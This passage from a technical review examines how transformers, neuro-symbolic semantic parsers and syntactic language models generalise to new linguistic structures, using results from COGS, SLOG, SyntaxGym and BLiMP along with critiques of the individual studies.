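| Distinct parse trees | Typical result |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | Stable, but the network applies the main-clause rule only to structures it has seen |
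| 5 to 20 | Accuracy swings during training and differs between seeds |
| 50 or more | Stable, and the network applies the main-clause rule to new structures too |

To measure the swings, they tested each network every 2,000 steps and averaged the change in accuracy from one test to the next. Accuracy on familiar kinds of sentence stayed stable throughout and ended at 100% for every seed, so ordinary validation would not have revealed the swings.

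More variety can also lead networks to the wrong rule. In another experiment, 99% of the copied statements had no clause inside the subject. Making the remaining 1% more varied eventually stabilised training, but the networks settled on the first-auxiliary rule. Variety makes a network settle on a general rule, and the balance of the data determines which one. Qin and colleagues think this also explains grokking on these tasks: the correct rule may take over late when the data support both rules, but a network learns a rule without delay when the data clearly support only that one.

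The baseline for any remedy is therefore much higher than the early results suggest. A fair comparison needs an unmodified transformer of suitable depth, trained for long enough as a language model on varied sentences, with the run repeated over many seeds.

### What a pattern matcher can reach

Some experiments remove grammar and test which combinations of familiar parts a transformer can handle. *The Coverage Principle* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) begins with a learner that only matches patterns. This learner treats two pieces of input as interchangeable if they have always led to the same answer in the same context.

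Suppose Carol is Ann's mother, Ben's aunt and Dan's teacher. The learner's data includes the six answers below but never mentions Carol.

| | Birthplace | Job | Instrument | Pet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's mother | Leeds | nurse | cello | *out of reach* |
| Ben's aunt | Leeds | nurse | *within reach* | *out of reach* |
| Dan's teacher | *out of reach* | *out of reach* | *out of reach* | cat |

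"Ann's mother" and "Ben's aunt" have the same answers to the two questions they share, so the learner can swap one for the other and infer that Ben's aunt also plays the cello. "Dan's teacher" shares no question with the others, so the learner has no reason to link her to them. The coverage of a training set consists of its examples and everything a learner can reach from them through such swaps. According to the coverage principle, if a learner can generalise only through swaps, the training data do not determine its answers outside the coverage.

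For such a learner this is close to a matter of definition. Whether transformers behave like one is an empirical question. Chang and colleagues trained eight-layer transformers on an artificial version of the task,

f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃),

where f₁ and f₂ are random lookup tables over 50 symbols. In the example, x₁ is Ann, x₂ is "mother", f₁ returns Carol and x₃ is the question about her. In principle a single shared context is enough to link two pairs. In practice, the networks quickly learned combinations with many shared contexts, while those with few were still lagging after long training.

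Accuracy stayed at chance, one in 50, on items that required a table entry absent from the training data. This is weak support for the principle, because no learner could beat chance on a random entry it had never seen. The difference in speed between well-supported and poorly supported combinations is better evidence that transformers rely on swaps.

The principle also predicts that doubling the number of symbols requires at least four times as many examples, because n symbols form n² possible pairs (x₁, x₂) and the network needs separate evidence for each. The experiments confirmed this growth, and networks with 20 times as many parameters needed just as much data.

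Chain of thought reduced the amount of training data needed, because it splits the task into two simple lookups. It helped much less when one input affected the answer by two routes, as would happen if the answer depended on Ann as well as her mother. In such tasks the networks formed separate internal representations of "Carol" for different contexts, and even with chain of thought they had to be trained on nearly all the combinations.

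Random tables are designed to rule out other ways to generalise, such as using the fact that 3 + 5 equals 5 + 3 or reusing one operation in several positions. Natural language has regularities of this kind, so the coverage principle may underestimate how well networks generalise on it.

### New sequences, old functions

A combination of operations can be absent from the training data but equivalent to one the network has already learned. For example, sorting the letters of a word and then taking the most frequent one gives the same result as taking the most frequent letter and then sorting it, since sorting a single letter changes nothing. A network that has learned the first sequence will pass a test on the second without combining anything.

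In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) call this composition equivalence and show how much it can inflate results. They trained small transformers on sequences of operations and tested them on sequences absent from training. Some transformers gave only the final output, and others wrote out every intermediate result.

In one dataset, each operation replaced letters according to a random one-to-one table, so no two sequences of operations had the same effect. Networks that gave only the final output scored 0% on new sequences of every length from two to six. When Pruthi and colleagues padded the sequences with an operation that does nothing, the same design scored almost perfectly, because many of the new sequences now differed from training sequences only in where the padding was.

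The second dataset used ordinary string operations, such as sorting letters or extracting vowels. Networks that gave only the final output scored 4% when no test sequence had an equivalent in training, and 70% when all of them did. These figures count two sequences as equivalent if they give the same output for at least 1% of inputs. Raising that threshold to 95% raises the 4% score to 84%, because the test then includes many sequences with partial equivalents in training. Larger networks, with 12 layers, showed similar trends.

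The transformers in earlier reports of single-pass composition may therefore have been recognising familiar functions rather than composing operations. Tests of composition should use combinations that produce new results as well as new sequences.

Networks that wrote out intermediate results were almost perfect on both datasets when the training and test sequences had the same length. They did well on other lengths only if these were close to the training length. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this mainly to module coverage, which concerns whether each operation appears in the same positions and next to the same neighbours in training as in testing. For sequences of k operations, they measure the mismatch in positions as

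D = (1/k) Σⱼ KL(P_test(Tⱼ) ‖ P_train(Tⱼ)).

Here Tⱼ is the operation in position j, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. For both kinds of network, accuracy fell steadily as D rose. When a network writes out the steps, its training data need not include every whole combination, but they must still include each operation in the positions where it will later occur.

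Pretrained models show a similar pattern. Pruthi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict the output of short programs. Accuracy on new programs rose substantially when the training set contained other implementations of the same function, and only slightly otherwise. Replacing the function names with random strings did not change this pattern. This evidence is weaker than that from the controlled experiments, because nobody outside Meta knows exactly what the pretraining data contained and the programs differed in many ways at once.

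### When scale helps

With enough different tasks, standard networks can learn to combine parts. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, built tasks from a bank of M modules, each of them a matrix of weights Θₖ. A task picks a few modules and mixes them in proportions zₖ to turn an input x into the output

y = Ω ReLU(Σ zₖ Θₖ x),

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and Ω is the same for all tasks. The network receives x and a description of the task, and has to handle mixtures it has never met.

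Most of the experiments used multilayer perceptrons, networks without attention that also form part of every transformer layer. They generalised better as the number of training tasks grew, and the number they needed rose more slowly than the number of possible tasks. It rose even more slowly for transformers. Larger networks also generalised better when there was enough data. With 16 modules and three per task, perceptrons explained at least 95% of the variance in the outputs of unseen tasks. This held for all six ways that Redhardt and colleagues described the task, including by examples alone.

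Redhardt and colleagues prove that a perceptron can approximate every such task with a number of neurons that grows only linearly with M. The number needed to memorise all the tasks grows exponentially with the number of modules each task combines, so the general solution needs far fewer neurons when there are many tasks. The proof does not establish that training will find the general solution.

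The training tasks must also include every module, and the modules must not fall into groups that never mix. If module A appears only with B, and C only with D, the training data contain no evidence about how A and C combine.

Scaling up worked in Redhardt's experiments but did not fix the failures that Chang and Pruthi found, most likely because the tasks combine their parts differently. Redhardt's modules act on the same input simultaneously and their effects are added, so a network can learn each contribution separately. In a lookup chain or a sequence of string operations, the second step needs the result of the first. Redhardt's result is therefore not good evidence that scale will also solve chained tasks.

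Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, found that vision models also generalised better when they saw more concepts in more combinations, and that more data alone did not have this effect. In *COGITAO* (2025), a set of visual reasoning puzzles, enlarging transformers from 1 million to 25 million parameters did not noticeably improve their performance on new combinations. That study used a fixed 100,000 training examples, so it does not contradict Redhardt and colleagues, who found that larger models do better when there is enough data.

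### Structure inside the network

If a network has truly learned what "twice" means, the step from "jump" to "jump twice" should look much the same inside it as the step from "walk" to "walk twice". Mathematicians call a mapping that preserves combinations in this way a homomorphism. An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, measure how far a network departs from this ideal. Their homomorphism error is the average of

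d(Φ(e₁ ∘ e₂), Φ(e₁) ⋆ Φ(e₂)),

where Φ(e) is the network's internal vector for expression e, ∘ joins two expressions, d is a distance and ⋆ is a small separate model that learns to predict the combined vector from its parts.

An and Du tested it on tasks in the style of SCAN, a 2018 benchmark in which networks translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In the main experiment, small transformers trained on commands with two basic actions and were tested on commands with five to twelve. An and Du inserted up to 15 meaningless words into the training commands. As the number rose, the error for words like "twice" increased and accuracy on the longer commands fell, though only from about 47% to 42%. A curve fitted to the averages for each noise level had an R² of 0.73, so the error accounted for about three-quarters of this small variation in accuracy.

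The measure was less informative in other experiments. Changing the depth from one layer to ten hardly affected the error or the accuracy. Networks trained on commands with only one basic action had two to three times the error of those trained on commands with two or more, but their accuracy ranged from 35% to 47%, which overlapped with the others' 40% to 60%.

An and Du also added the error to the training objective as a penalty. Accuracy improved modestly, by a margin unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.023), but the penalty may have helped for reasons that have little to do with composition. In the penalty, the target vector for "jump twice" is the average of the vectors for "jump" and "twice", and the auxiliary model receives both. The auxiliary model could therefore reach zero error by averaging them, whatever the network had learned.

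A clear internal structure also does not guarantee that a model can use it. Chen, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information*, compiled ten ways of transforming English sentences, such as turning active sentences into passives or statements into questions. During the pretraining of Pythia-410M, a small language model, its internal vectors for these transformations separated into distinct clusters. Murty and colleagues had similarly found that the computations of their small transformers came to resemble correct parse trees, even in networks that failed the test.

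Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on single transformations and some pairs, adjusting only about 0.5% of its parameters. The model got 96.4% of single transformations exactly right, but none right on two pairs of transformations it had not seen together. That zero overstates the effect of novelty, because the model also scored 0% on familiar pairs without the intermediate sentence. With that sentence, it scored 82.7% on familiar pairs and 4.9% on new ones. A version trained without intermediate sentences did slightly better on the new pairs, at 8.5%.

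On a looser measure, which accepts any answer that shares most of its words with the correct one, the model scored 87% on familiar pairs and 46% on new ones without the intermediate sentence. This measure is too lenient to show much, since a statement and the corresponding question often contain the same words. The training set was also small, with about 2,000 examples of each single transformation and 500 of each pair, and it covered few of the possible pairs. That is little variety for learning how transformations combine, by the standards of Redhardt and colleagues, so the experiment does not test how the same model would do with many more pairs.

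## Adding a grammar to semantic parsers

A semantic parser translates a sentence into a formula that represents who did what to whom. In a neuro-symbolic parser, a neural network labels the words and hand-written rules combine them into a formula. On tests of structural generalisation, these parsers have scored far higher than networks that generate the whole formula. But part of that lead comes from the format of the formulas, and part from choices the designers made with the test in mind.

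### Sentences and formulas

In COGS, the formula for "A cat on a mat ate a fish" is

cat(x₁) ∧ cat.nmod.on(x₁, x₄) ∧ mat(x₄) ∧ eat.agent(x₅, x₁) ∧ eat.theme(x₅, x₇) ∧ fish(x₇).

Each variable's number is the position of its word, counting from zero, so x₁ is the cat, x₄ the mat, x₇ the fish and x₅ the event of eating. The agent is the eater, the theme is the thing eaten, and "nmod.on" means that the cat is on the mat. A typical wrong answer contains eat.agent(x₅, x₄), which makes the mat the eater.

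Kim and Linzen provide 24,155 training examples and test 21 kinds of generalisation with 1,000 sentences each. Eighteen are lexical and three are structural. In one structural case, phrases like "on a mat" describe only objects in training but describe subjects in the test. The other two test deeper nesting, one of prepositional phrases and one of "that" clauses, with up to two levels in training and three to twelve in the test. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the official formula symbol for symbol. Transformers trained from scratch averaged 35%, with a standard deviation of six points across five seeds, and scored close to zero on the structural cases.

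Later networks did much better on COGS, but almost entirely on the lexical cases. T5, a pretrained transformer from Google, reached 83% overall and 3% on the structural ones. Li, Donatelli and colleagues (2023), in *SLOG*, therefore built a test with 17 structural categories and no lexical ones. It covers four kinds of novelty:

- **Depth.** Training includes nesting up to depth four but skips depth three. The test covers depth three and depths five to twelve. It adds centre embedding, where one clause interrupts another, as in "the mouse that the cat that the dog chased held".
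- **Modifiers.** Prepositional phrases and relative clauses describe only direct objects in training, but subjects and indirect objects in the test.
- **Gaps.** Training has relative clauses and questions about subjects and direct objects. The test asks about indirect objects, as in "Who did Emma give a cake to?"
- **Questions.** The test combines familiar question words with new verb types or longer distances, as in "What did Emma say that the cat found?"

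The 32,755 training examples contain relative clauses ("Noah saw the cat that froze") and questions ("What did Emma see?"), and leave out only certain positions and combinations.

### How the output format changes the score

Writing the right formula takes more than understanding the sentence. In *ReCOGS*, Wu, Manning and Potts (2023) altered the COGS data in ways that should not affect how hard the sentences are to understand, and trained small networks from scratch with 20 seeds per setting. COGS writes each variable as three tokens (an "x", an underscore and a number). Deleting the "x" and the underscore raised a transformer's accuracy from 62% to 81% on sentences whose object was a name that had appeared only in isolation in training. In the training formulas, a comma comes before "x" about ten times as often as before "Emma", the most common name, so a network easily writes "x" where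 a name belongs.

Deeper nesting also makes the formulas longer and introduces variable numbers that never occur in training. Kim and Linzen had already noticed that 90% of the errors on deep nesting were formulas that stopped too early. Wu and colleagues joined existing training examples end to end, which gave the networks practice with long formulas but no deeper nesting. The best scores they list for networks that write formulas directly were 25% for deeper nesting of "that" clauses and 35% for prepositional phrases. Training on the joined examples raised accuracy far above both, so much of the apparent failure on depth had come from the length of the formulas.

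Accuracy on modified subjects was harder to improve. In the original data, phrases like "on a mat" always come late in the sentence and so involve high variable numbers. When Wu and colleagues moved some modified objects to the front of their sentences, the transformer's accuracy on modified subjects rose from 0% to 19%, and inserting "um" into some sentences brought it to 21%. Another change raised accuracy to 83%, but this change put phrases like "painting the spaceship" after subjects in the training data and labelled them like prepositional phrases, so the network no longer had to infer that subjects can have modifiers.

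Wu and colleagues also question whether this case is fair. A learner that has seen modifiers only on objects might reasonably conclude that they belong only there, since languages often treat subjects and objects differently. The training data fit both that rule and one that allows modifiers on any noun phrase, so the case tests inductive bias. A grammar can supply the bias towards the general rule by treating every noun phrase alike.

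The revised benchmark, ReCOGS, gives variables random numbers, and its scoring ignores their names and the order of the formula's parts. Transformers still averaged only 4.5% on modified subjects. SLOG adopted similar scoring, which raised T5's result from 23.4% to 40.6%, but it still numbers variables by word position. Its test formulas run to 599 tokens, against at most 229 in training. Neither T5 nor Meta's early language model LLaMA got any deeply nested example right when the formula was longer than the training maximum. Vegner and colleagues warn that success or failure on COGS may reflect how its data were built. They consider SLOG a compelling test, but part of their warning applies to it too.

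### AM-Parser: pieces of a graph

AM-Parser dates from 2018 and originally turned ordinary sentences into graphs of their meaning. Weißenhorn, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers*, adapted it to COGS. It works in four steps:

1. A neural tagger gives each word a small piece of graph, which may have open slots. "Ate" gets a node for eating, with one slot for the agent and one for the theme. Words that add no meaning get an empty tag.
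2. Another neural component scores possible links between words, and the parser looks for the best-scoring tree in which the pieces fit together.
3. Two fixed operations assemble the graph. "Apply" fills a slot, for instance by putting the fish into the theme slot. "Modify" attaches a description, such as "on a mat", to the cat.
4. A program converts the graph into a formula.

The operations can repeat to any depth, and the networks never have to generate a long formula or number its variables. With word vectors from BERT, a pretrained transformer that represents each word in its context, AM-Parser scored 98.4% ± 0.9 on COGS after training on an enlarged set with 100 examples for each word under test. It scored 78.3% ± 22.9 after training on the standard set, which has one example for each of these words. The extra examples add no new structures, so much of the instability on the standard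 set probably came from the lexical cases.

Weißenhorn and colleagues also gave parse information to BART, another pretrained transformer, as part of its input. BART still failed on the structural cases, much like McCoy and colleagues' recurrent network when given parse trees as brackets in the text.

### A grammar that encodes direction

AM-Parser's two operations ignore word order, so only the learned scores determine whether "the cat" or "the mat" fills the agent slot of "ate". *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (Wei, July 2026) builds word order into the labels with a simplified version of Combinatory Categorial Grammar (CCG).

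In CCG, a word's type shows what it combines with and on which side. NP is a noun phrase and S a sentence. An intransitive verb has the type S\NP, which means it needs a noun phrase on its left to form a sentence. "Ate" has the type (S\NP)/NP, so it first takes a noun phrase on its right and then one on its left.

The system passes the sentence through BERT, drops words such as "a" and "did", and assigns one of 26 types to each remaining word. BERT itself stays unchanged, and the part that learns to assign types has only 30,000 parameters. After that, 37 fixed rules merge neighbouring words and phrases:

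| Merge | Types | Result | Relation recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| on + mat | PP/NP + NP | NP\NP | None |
| cat + on mat | NP + NP\NP | NP | "On mat" describes the cat |
| ate + fish | (S\NP)/NP + NP | S\NP | The fish is the theme |
| cat on mat + ate fish | NP + S\NP | S | The cat is the agent |

The rules also allow "mat" and "ate fish" to form a sentence, but that leaves "on" with nothing to combine with. No parse of the whole sentence makes the mat the eater, so the rules give the right answer whenever the tagger chooses the right types.

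### Results on SLOG

The table gives average accuracy in percent, with standard deviations across five seeds, or ten for the CCG system. DeBERTa, a more recent encoder (the network that supplies the word vectors), replaces BERT in the last column.

| SLOG category | T5 | LLaMA | AM-Parser | CCG with BERT | CCG with DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 17 categories | 40.6 ± 1.0 | 40.1 ± 1.8 | 70.8 ± 4.3 | 75.9 ± 6.4 | 90.7 ± 4.9 |
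| Centre embedding, depth 5–12 | 0 | 0 | 99.5 ± 0.4 | 80.6 ± 8.3 | 99.3 ± 1.8 |
| "That" clauses, depth 5–12 | 5.3 ± 0.4 | 12.1 ± 0.7 | 100 | 17.7 ± 34.7 | 64.8 ± 26.3 |
| Prepositional phrase on subject | 0.8 ± 0.5 | 28.9 ± 3.5 | 57.6 ± 8.1 | 92.8 ± 4.0 | 94.5 ± 4.8 |
| Relative clause on subject | 0.2 ± 0.2 | 29.5 ± 3.4 | 55.8 ± 8.4 | 61.9 ± 11.6 | 52.0 ± 4.1 |
| Relative clause about indirect object | 0 | 2.5 ± 3.2 | 0 | 96.9 ± 3.0 | 97.8 ± 2.3 |
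| Question across a clause boundary | 24.9 ± 5.1 | 3.0 ± 4.7 | 0 | 48.4 ± 19.1 | 84.7 ± 15.1 |

The T5 and LLaMA scores date from 2023 and come from T5-base and a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, so they are a poor guide to what current large models can do.

Fixed rules help with depth but do not make accuracy stable. On nested "that" clauses, runs of the CCG system with BERT range from 0% to 99.6%. Average accuracy is already low at depth three (18.8%), although training included depth four, so unfamiliar depth is not the main problem. The rules work whenever the types are right, so the tagger must be mislabelling words in these sentences.

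AM-Parser's results vary most on questions with verbs like "sell" and "give". It scored 29.4% ± 33.5 on those about the direct object. Given "What did Emma sell to Liam?", it tended to treat "what" as the seller, because the tag it needed for "sell" was rare in training. It fails on questions across a clause boundary, such as "What did Ava say that the cat saw?", because the link between "saw" and "what" has to cross another link, which the rules in this version of the parser do not allow. A version that allows crossing links scored 36% on these questions but did worse on most other categories.

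With BERT, the CCG system's overall lead over AM-Parser is five points, which could be due to chance given the spread between seeds. The 90.7% is a much larger improvement, but Wei tried nine encoders and the other eight scored between 69.8% and 79.9%. Two of the larger encoders did worse than their smaller versions. The results therefore don't show that such systems improve steadily with better encoders. Wei also did not test AM-Parser with DeBERTa.

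### What remains when the formulas get shorter

The comparison with T5 and LLaMA is also less one-sided than it looks in the table. Li and colleagues repeated their tests with a more compact format that has no variables, in which "A cat slept" becomes sleep(agent=cat).

| SLOG category | T5, full format | T5, compact | LLaMA, full format | LLaMA, compact | AM-Parser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 17 categories | 40.6 | 72.7 | 40.1 | 71.3 | 70.8 |
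| Prepositional phrase on subject | 0.8 | 73.2 | 28.9 | 93.4 | 57.6 |
| "That" clauses, depth 5–12 | 5.3 | 46.2 | 12.1 | 44.1 | 100 |
| Centre embedding, depth 5–12 | 0 | 7.8 | 0 | 9.4 | 99.5 |

AM-Parser's overall lead disappears. Li and colleagues advise against comparing the two formats because the compact one can lose meaning. For example, want(agent=cat, xcomp=sleep(agent=cat)) doesn't specify whether the cat that wants something is the cat that sleeps. Wu and colleagues call high scores in this format partly illusory for the same reason. But no noun occurs twice in a SLOG sentence, so a program can recover the full formula. AM-Parser also leaves variable numbering to a program, so the compact format is arguably the fairer comparison.

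Pretraining accounts for much of the improvement. A transformer trained from scratch reached only 28.7% in the compact format and 0.2% on subjects with prepositional phrases. Such subjects surely appeared in the text used to pretrain T5, LLaMA and BERT, so neither the scores of T5 and LLaMA nor those of the neuro-symbolic parsers, which use BERT, are clear evidence of generalisation from the training set alone. AM-Parser depends less on pretraining, since it still scored 91.1% on COGS without BERT when trained on the enlarged training set.

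Parsers with a grammar still have a large advantage on deep nesting, especially on centre embedding. Extra pretraining on syntactic transformations raised T5's accuracy there by only 8 to 14 points in *Strengthening Structural Inductive Biases by Pre-training to Perform Syntactic Transformations* (2024). This advantage matters for testing whether a system has learned a rule, but much less for everyday use, because people rarely go beyond two levels of centre embedding and SLOG's tests of it begin at five.

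### How much the designers put in

Before any training, Wei's rules recover the right relations for 99.92% of the SLOG test sentences that contain relations, as long as they are given the correct types. The experiment therefore tests whether a network can choose the types, but not whether it could discover how they combine.

Knowledge of the test categories also shaped the types. Twenty of them cover COGS, and Wei added four for the relative clauses and questions in SLOG. The paper states that the training data contain neither, which would mean that the designer had supplied these types purely in anticipation of the test. That description is wrong. Li and colleagues put both constructions into the training set, so anyone writing a grammar for the training sentences would need such types. (The paper also treats the COGS and SLOG training sets as identical, although SLOG's is about 8,600 examples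 larger.)

The last two types are harder to defend. They distinguish roles that the other types would confuse, but one of them is used for relative clauses about indirect objects, such as "the cat that Emma gave a cake to", which occur only in the test. Wei argues that encoding direction explains why the CCG system with BERT beats AM-Parser on all five categories that move a modifier or a gap, by 29.9 points on average. Nearly two-thirds of that advantage comes from the indirect-object relative clauses, where AM-Parser scores zero, and the average lead on the other four categories is 13 points. The two systems also differ in their taggers and training methods, as Wei acknowledges, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of direction.

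Differences in scoring probably matter little between the two parsers. Wei compares only the relations between words and ignores the difference between "a" and "the". COGS formulas mark that difference, but a simple program could restore it from the sentence. The scoring differences matter more for T5 and LLaMA, which had to write every part of the formula. A more serious problem is that the paper describes the tagger's training target both as the type of each word and as the end state of the parse, in which every word but one is blank, and these descriptions are incompatible.

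### Learning the rules instead

An earlier system, from April, replaces the fixed parsing rules with a small network. *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (Wei, 2026) also starts from BERT and reduces each word to one of 32 codes. A neural cellular automaton then updates every position for up to 60 rounds, using only that position and its two neighbours. As the rounds proceed, information spreads along the sentence and phrases merge.

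The system scored 67.3% ± 0.2 across ten seeds, close to AM-Parser's average and far more stable. In every run, it got nine categories completely right, including all six that test depth, and four completely wrong. The categories in between were mixtures of solved and unsolved patterns. For example, questions with modified noun phrases averaged 41.4%, but Wei sorted them into ten grammatical patterns and found that the system got every question right in six patterns and none right in the other four.

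This only partly answers the objection that people had written the solution into the system. The network learns to combine words, but hand-written rules produced the parses it learns from, using 24 types that Wei designed, and fixed rules still turn its output into a formula. Its success on depth shows that a network can learn a parsing procedure from correct parses and repeat it more times than it did in training.

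The system scored 0% on prepositional phrases attached to subjects, while the later CCG system with BERT scored 92.8%. Both use the same encoder and nearly the same types, so the CCG system's hand-written rules most likely explain the difference. Those rules treat a noun phrase the same way on either side of the verb. The automaton did not learn to do this from examples with modifiers on only one side.

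Wei makes the same mistake about the training data when explaining the other failures, claiming that the system had never seen a question. The training data included "What did Emma see?", but the system failed to extend this familiar kind of question to a new kind of verb, scoring 0% on questions such as "What did Emma give to the cat?". T5 answered 98.5% of these correctly, even in the full format.

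### Beyond artificial English

COGS uses 503 nouns and 113 verbs. According to Kim and Linzen, the sentence types in its grammar account for 70% to 80% of the sentences in five collections of English. But the grammar removes ambiguities that real readers have to resolve. In "Ava saw the ball in the bottle on the mat", the bottle is always on the mat, whereas in ordinary English "on the mat" might describe where Ava saw the ball. A parser for real text must choose between several parses that its rules allow. Wei's systems do not have to make this choice on SLOG, and their short lists of types leave out some standard parts of CCG.

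AM-Parser also parses ordinary sentences accurately in all the major collections of hand-annotated meaning graphs, so a grammar-based parser can work on more than artificial English. However, as Weißenhorn and colleagues note, a slightly extended BART set a new record on one of these collections in 2021, although BART fails on the structural cases in COGS. A network without a built-in grammar can evidently parse ordinary text very well, probably because pretraining has exposed it to most of the structures in such text.

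## Training language models on parse trees

A syntactic language model predicts text, unlike a semantic parser, and also predicts or uses each sentence's parse tree. When both are trained on the same small amount of text, syntactic language models usually do much better than plain transformers on tests of English grammar. In the largest experiment so far, which used about 100 billion tokens, the lead was only about two percentage points. The best tree model in that experiment did no better on general tasks than a model with meaningless extra tokens.

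### Writing a tree as text

In "Cats chase mice", the verb phrase (VP) "chase mice" is part of the sentence (S). The simplest syntactic language model writes the words and the tree as one sequence:

(S Cats (VP chase mice VP) S)

Each labelled bracket is a single token. An ordinary transformer then learns to predict the next token, whether it is a word or a bracket. If x stands for the words, y for the tree and z₁ to z_T for the combined sequence, the model computes

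p(x, y) = ∏ p(zₜ | z₁, …, zₜ₋₁).

For example, a verb becomes likely after "(VP". Linguists have annotated far too little text by hand, so the training trees come from a parser, a program that works out a sentence's parse tree.

Scoring a minimal pair requires the probability of each sentence's words alone, which is the sum of p(x, y) over all possible trees y. There are too many trees to add up, so researchers typically use up to 300 likely ones, found either by a separate parser or by the model's own search. This partial sum can only underestimate the true probability, and it takes far more computation than scoring a sentence with a plain model.

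### Building trees into attention

Sartran, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Grammars*, also make attention follow the tree. Their network receives every closing bracket twice. In "The blue bird sings", it handles the subject in three steps:

1. **Compose.** At the first bracket that closes "the blue bird", attention covers only that phrase, and the network combines its parts into one vector.
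2. **Stack.** At the second closing bracket, attention covers the vectors of finished phrases, the brackets that are still open and any words outside a finished phrase.
3. **Continue.** Later positions follow the same rule. At "sings", the network can use the vector for the whole subject but can no longer attend to "blue" or "bird".

*Pushdown Layers* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) adds no tokens. Its network records each word's depth in the tree built so far. After "The dog is", the depths are 1, 1 and 0, because "the dog" is already a phrase and "is" has not joined one. When "happy" follows, the network selects an earlier phrase to connect it to. If it selects "the dog", it first joins "is" with "happy" and then joins the result with "the dog", which puts all four words at depth 2. The network turns these depths into vectors and adds them to the attention keys, so it can learn to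 skip finished phrases, though every word remains accessible.

Yoshida, Someya and Oseki (2024), in *Tree-Planted Transformers*, need trees only during training. They got the best results with dependency trees, which link words directly instead of grouping them into phrases. In "The author next to the senators is good", "author" is one link away from "is", while "senators" is further away. A penalty during training pushes one attention head to favour words that are close in the tree. When the network predicts word i + 1, the target weight on an earlier word j is

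S(i, j) = exp(−D(i + 1, j)) / Σₖ exp(−D(i + 1, k)),

where D is the number of links between two words and k runs over all the earlier words. After training, the model runs like any other transformer, without a parser or a search over trees. Pretraining on strings of brackets, another way to give a standard transformer a bias towards nested structure, needs no parser at all.

In *GiLT* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the network generates text while building a dependency graph, in which a word can depend on several others, unlike in a tree. It adds information to the attention keys about how many links each word has, how far it is from the current word and how deep it lies in the graph. In "Writing long reports every week is boring", one attention head in GiLT attended to "Writing" at the word "is", while its counterpart in a plain transformer attended mostly to the nearest noun. *Dependency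 Transformer Grammars* (2024) also uses dependencies but writes them into the token sequence, which makes it slower. With one candidate structure per sentence, GiLT generated 43 tokens per second, compared with 24 for Dependency Transformer Grammars and 53 for a plain transformer.

### Gains from small corpora

All four papers use models trained on the same newspaper corpus of about 40 million words. The table shows the scores, in percent, for the best version of each method.

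| Method | SyntaxGym, plain | SyntaxGym, with structure | BLiMP, plain | BLiMP, with structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer Grammars | 69.5 | 82.5 | – | – |
| Pushdown Layers | 69.5 | 82.3 | 70.1 | 75.6 |
| Tree-Planted Transformers | 71.7 | 77.1 | – | – |
| GiLT | 72.1 | 79.7 | 75.1 | 75.7 |

The papers average the SyntaxGym suites in slightly different ways, and GiLT's BLiMP scores come from a tenth of the pairs, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

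The evidence for Transformer Grammars is the most reliable because Sartran and colleagues trained each kind of model from 100 random starting points. The standard deviation was about two points, so chance cannot explain a gain of 13. A transformer that received the trees as text, with no restriction on attention, scored 80.2%, so most of the gain came from the trees and only about two points came from restricting attention. Both models did better than Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model that scored 79.7% after training on far more text.

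Restricting attention also makes a model worse at predicting text. Perplexity on whole documents, which is lower when a model predicts better, was 26.3 for Transformer Grammars, 22.1 for a model trained on trees as text and 23.1 for one trained on plain text. Transformer Grammars were especially poor at predicting rare words and at repeating words from earlier sentences, which the network can reach only through the vectors for whole phrases.

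When Sartran and colleagues trained Transformer Grammars on incorrect trees, which always branched left, always branched right, or had their structure reversed, SyntaxGym scores fell to between 52% and 57%, well below those of a model trained on plain text. This shows that adding arbitrary brackets is not enough. But incorrect trees may do harm of their own, so a fairer control would add tokens that carry no information.

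Yoshida and colleagues added no tokens and used two other controls. Random distances gave 69.0% on SyntaxGym and distances along the sentence gave 70.1%, both slightly below the plain model's 71.7%. The five-point gain therefore depended on syntactic distances, although each setting had only two seeds. However, dependency trees lowered the score on sentences like "The child kicked in the chaos found her way back home", where a model passes by assigning low probability to words that would surprise a human reader. A model with a better grasp of the grammar might assign those words a higher probability and so score worse.

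GiLT's gain depends on the type of graph. The table shows the best of four versions, and the other three scored between 72.3% and 76.3% on SyntaxGym. A plain transformer with more layers and slightly more parameters than GiLT scored 71.8%, so size does not explain GiLT's gain.

Results for Pushdown Layers vary with the implementation. The original paper reports a gain of almost 13 points on SyntaxGym. When Huang and colleagues reimplemented the method for their comparison, their version gained 2.5 points on SyntaxGym and lost about one on BLiMP.

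Murty and colleagues also tested generalisation to deeper nesting. They trained six-layer networks on strings of 20 bracket types nested up to 10 levels deep, then had them choose the right closing bracket in strings nested 15 to 50 levels deep. Accuracy was 40.6% for a standard transformer and 68.3% with Pushdown Layers. Both networks were trained to predict how the brackets attach, so that extra training signal cannot explain the difference. The depth record helps with nesting that counting cannot handle, but the network still fails on almost a third of the deeper strings.

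### Finding trees without a parser

Some models learn parse trees from raw text. *Generative Pretrained Structured Transformers* (Hu, Ji and colleagues, 2024) trains two connected networks. The first reads the whole sentence, compares ways of joining neighbouring phrases and learns which tree best helps it recover each word from the surrounding words. The second generates the sentence from left to right, choosing at each step whether to produce a new word or join the last two phrases.

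After training on 116 million tokens of Wikipedia articles, this model, called GPST, scored 73.4% on SyntaxGym, compared with 66.6% for a GPT-2 of similar size. After training on 9 billion tokens of web text, a small GPST scored 0.7 points below GPT-2, and a medium-sized one scored 4.2 points above. Hu and colleagues warn that these scores vary a lot because the test is small. The medium GPT-2, for example, scored slightly below the small one.

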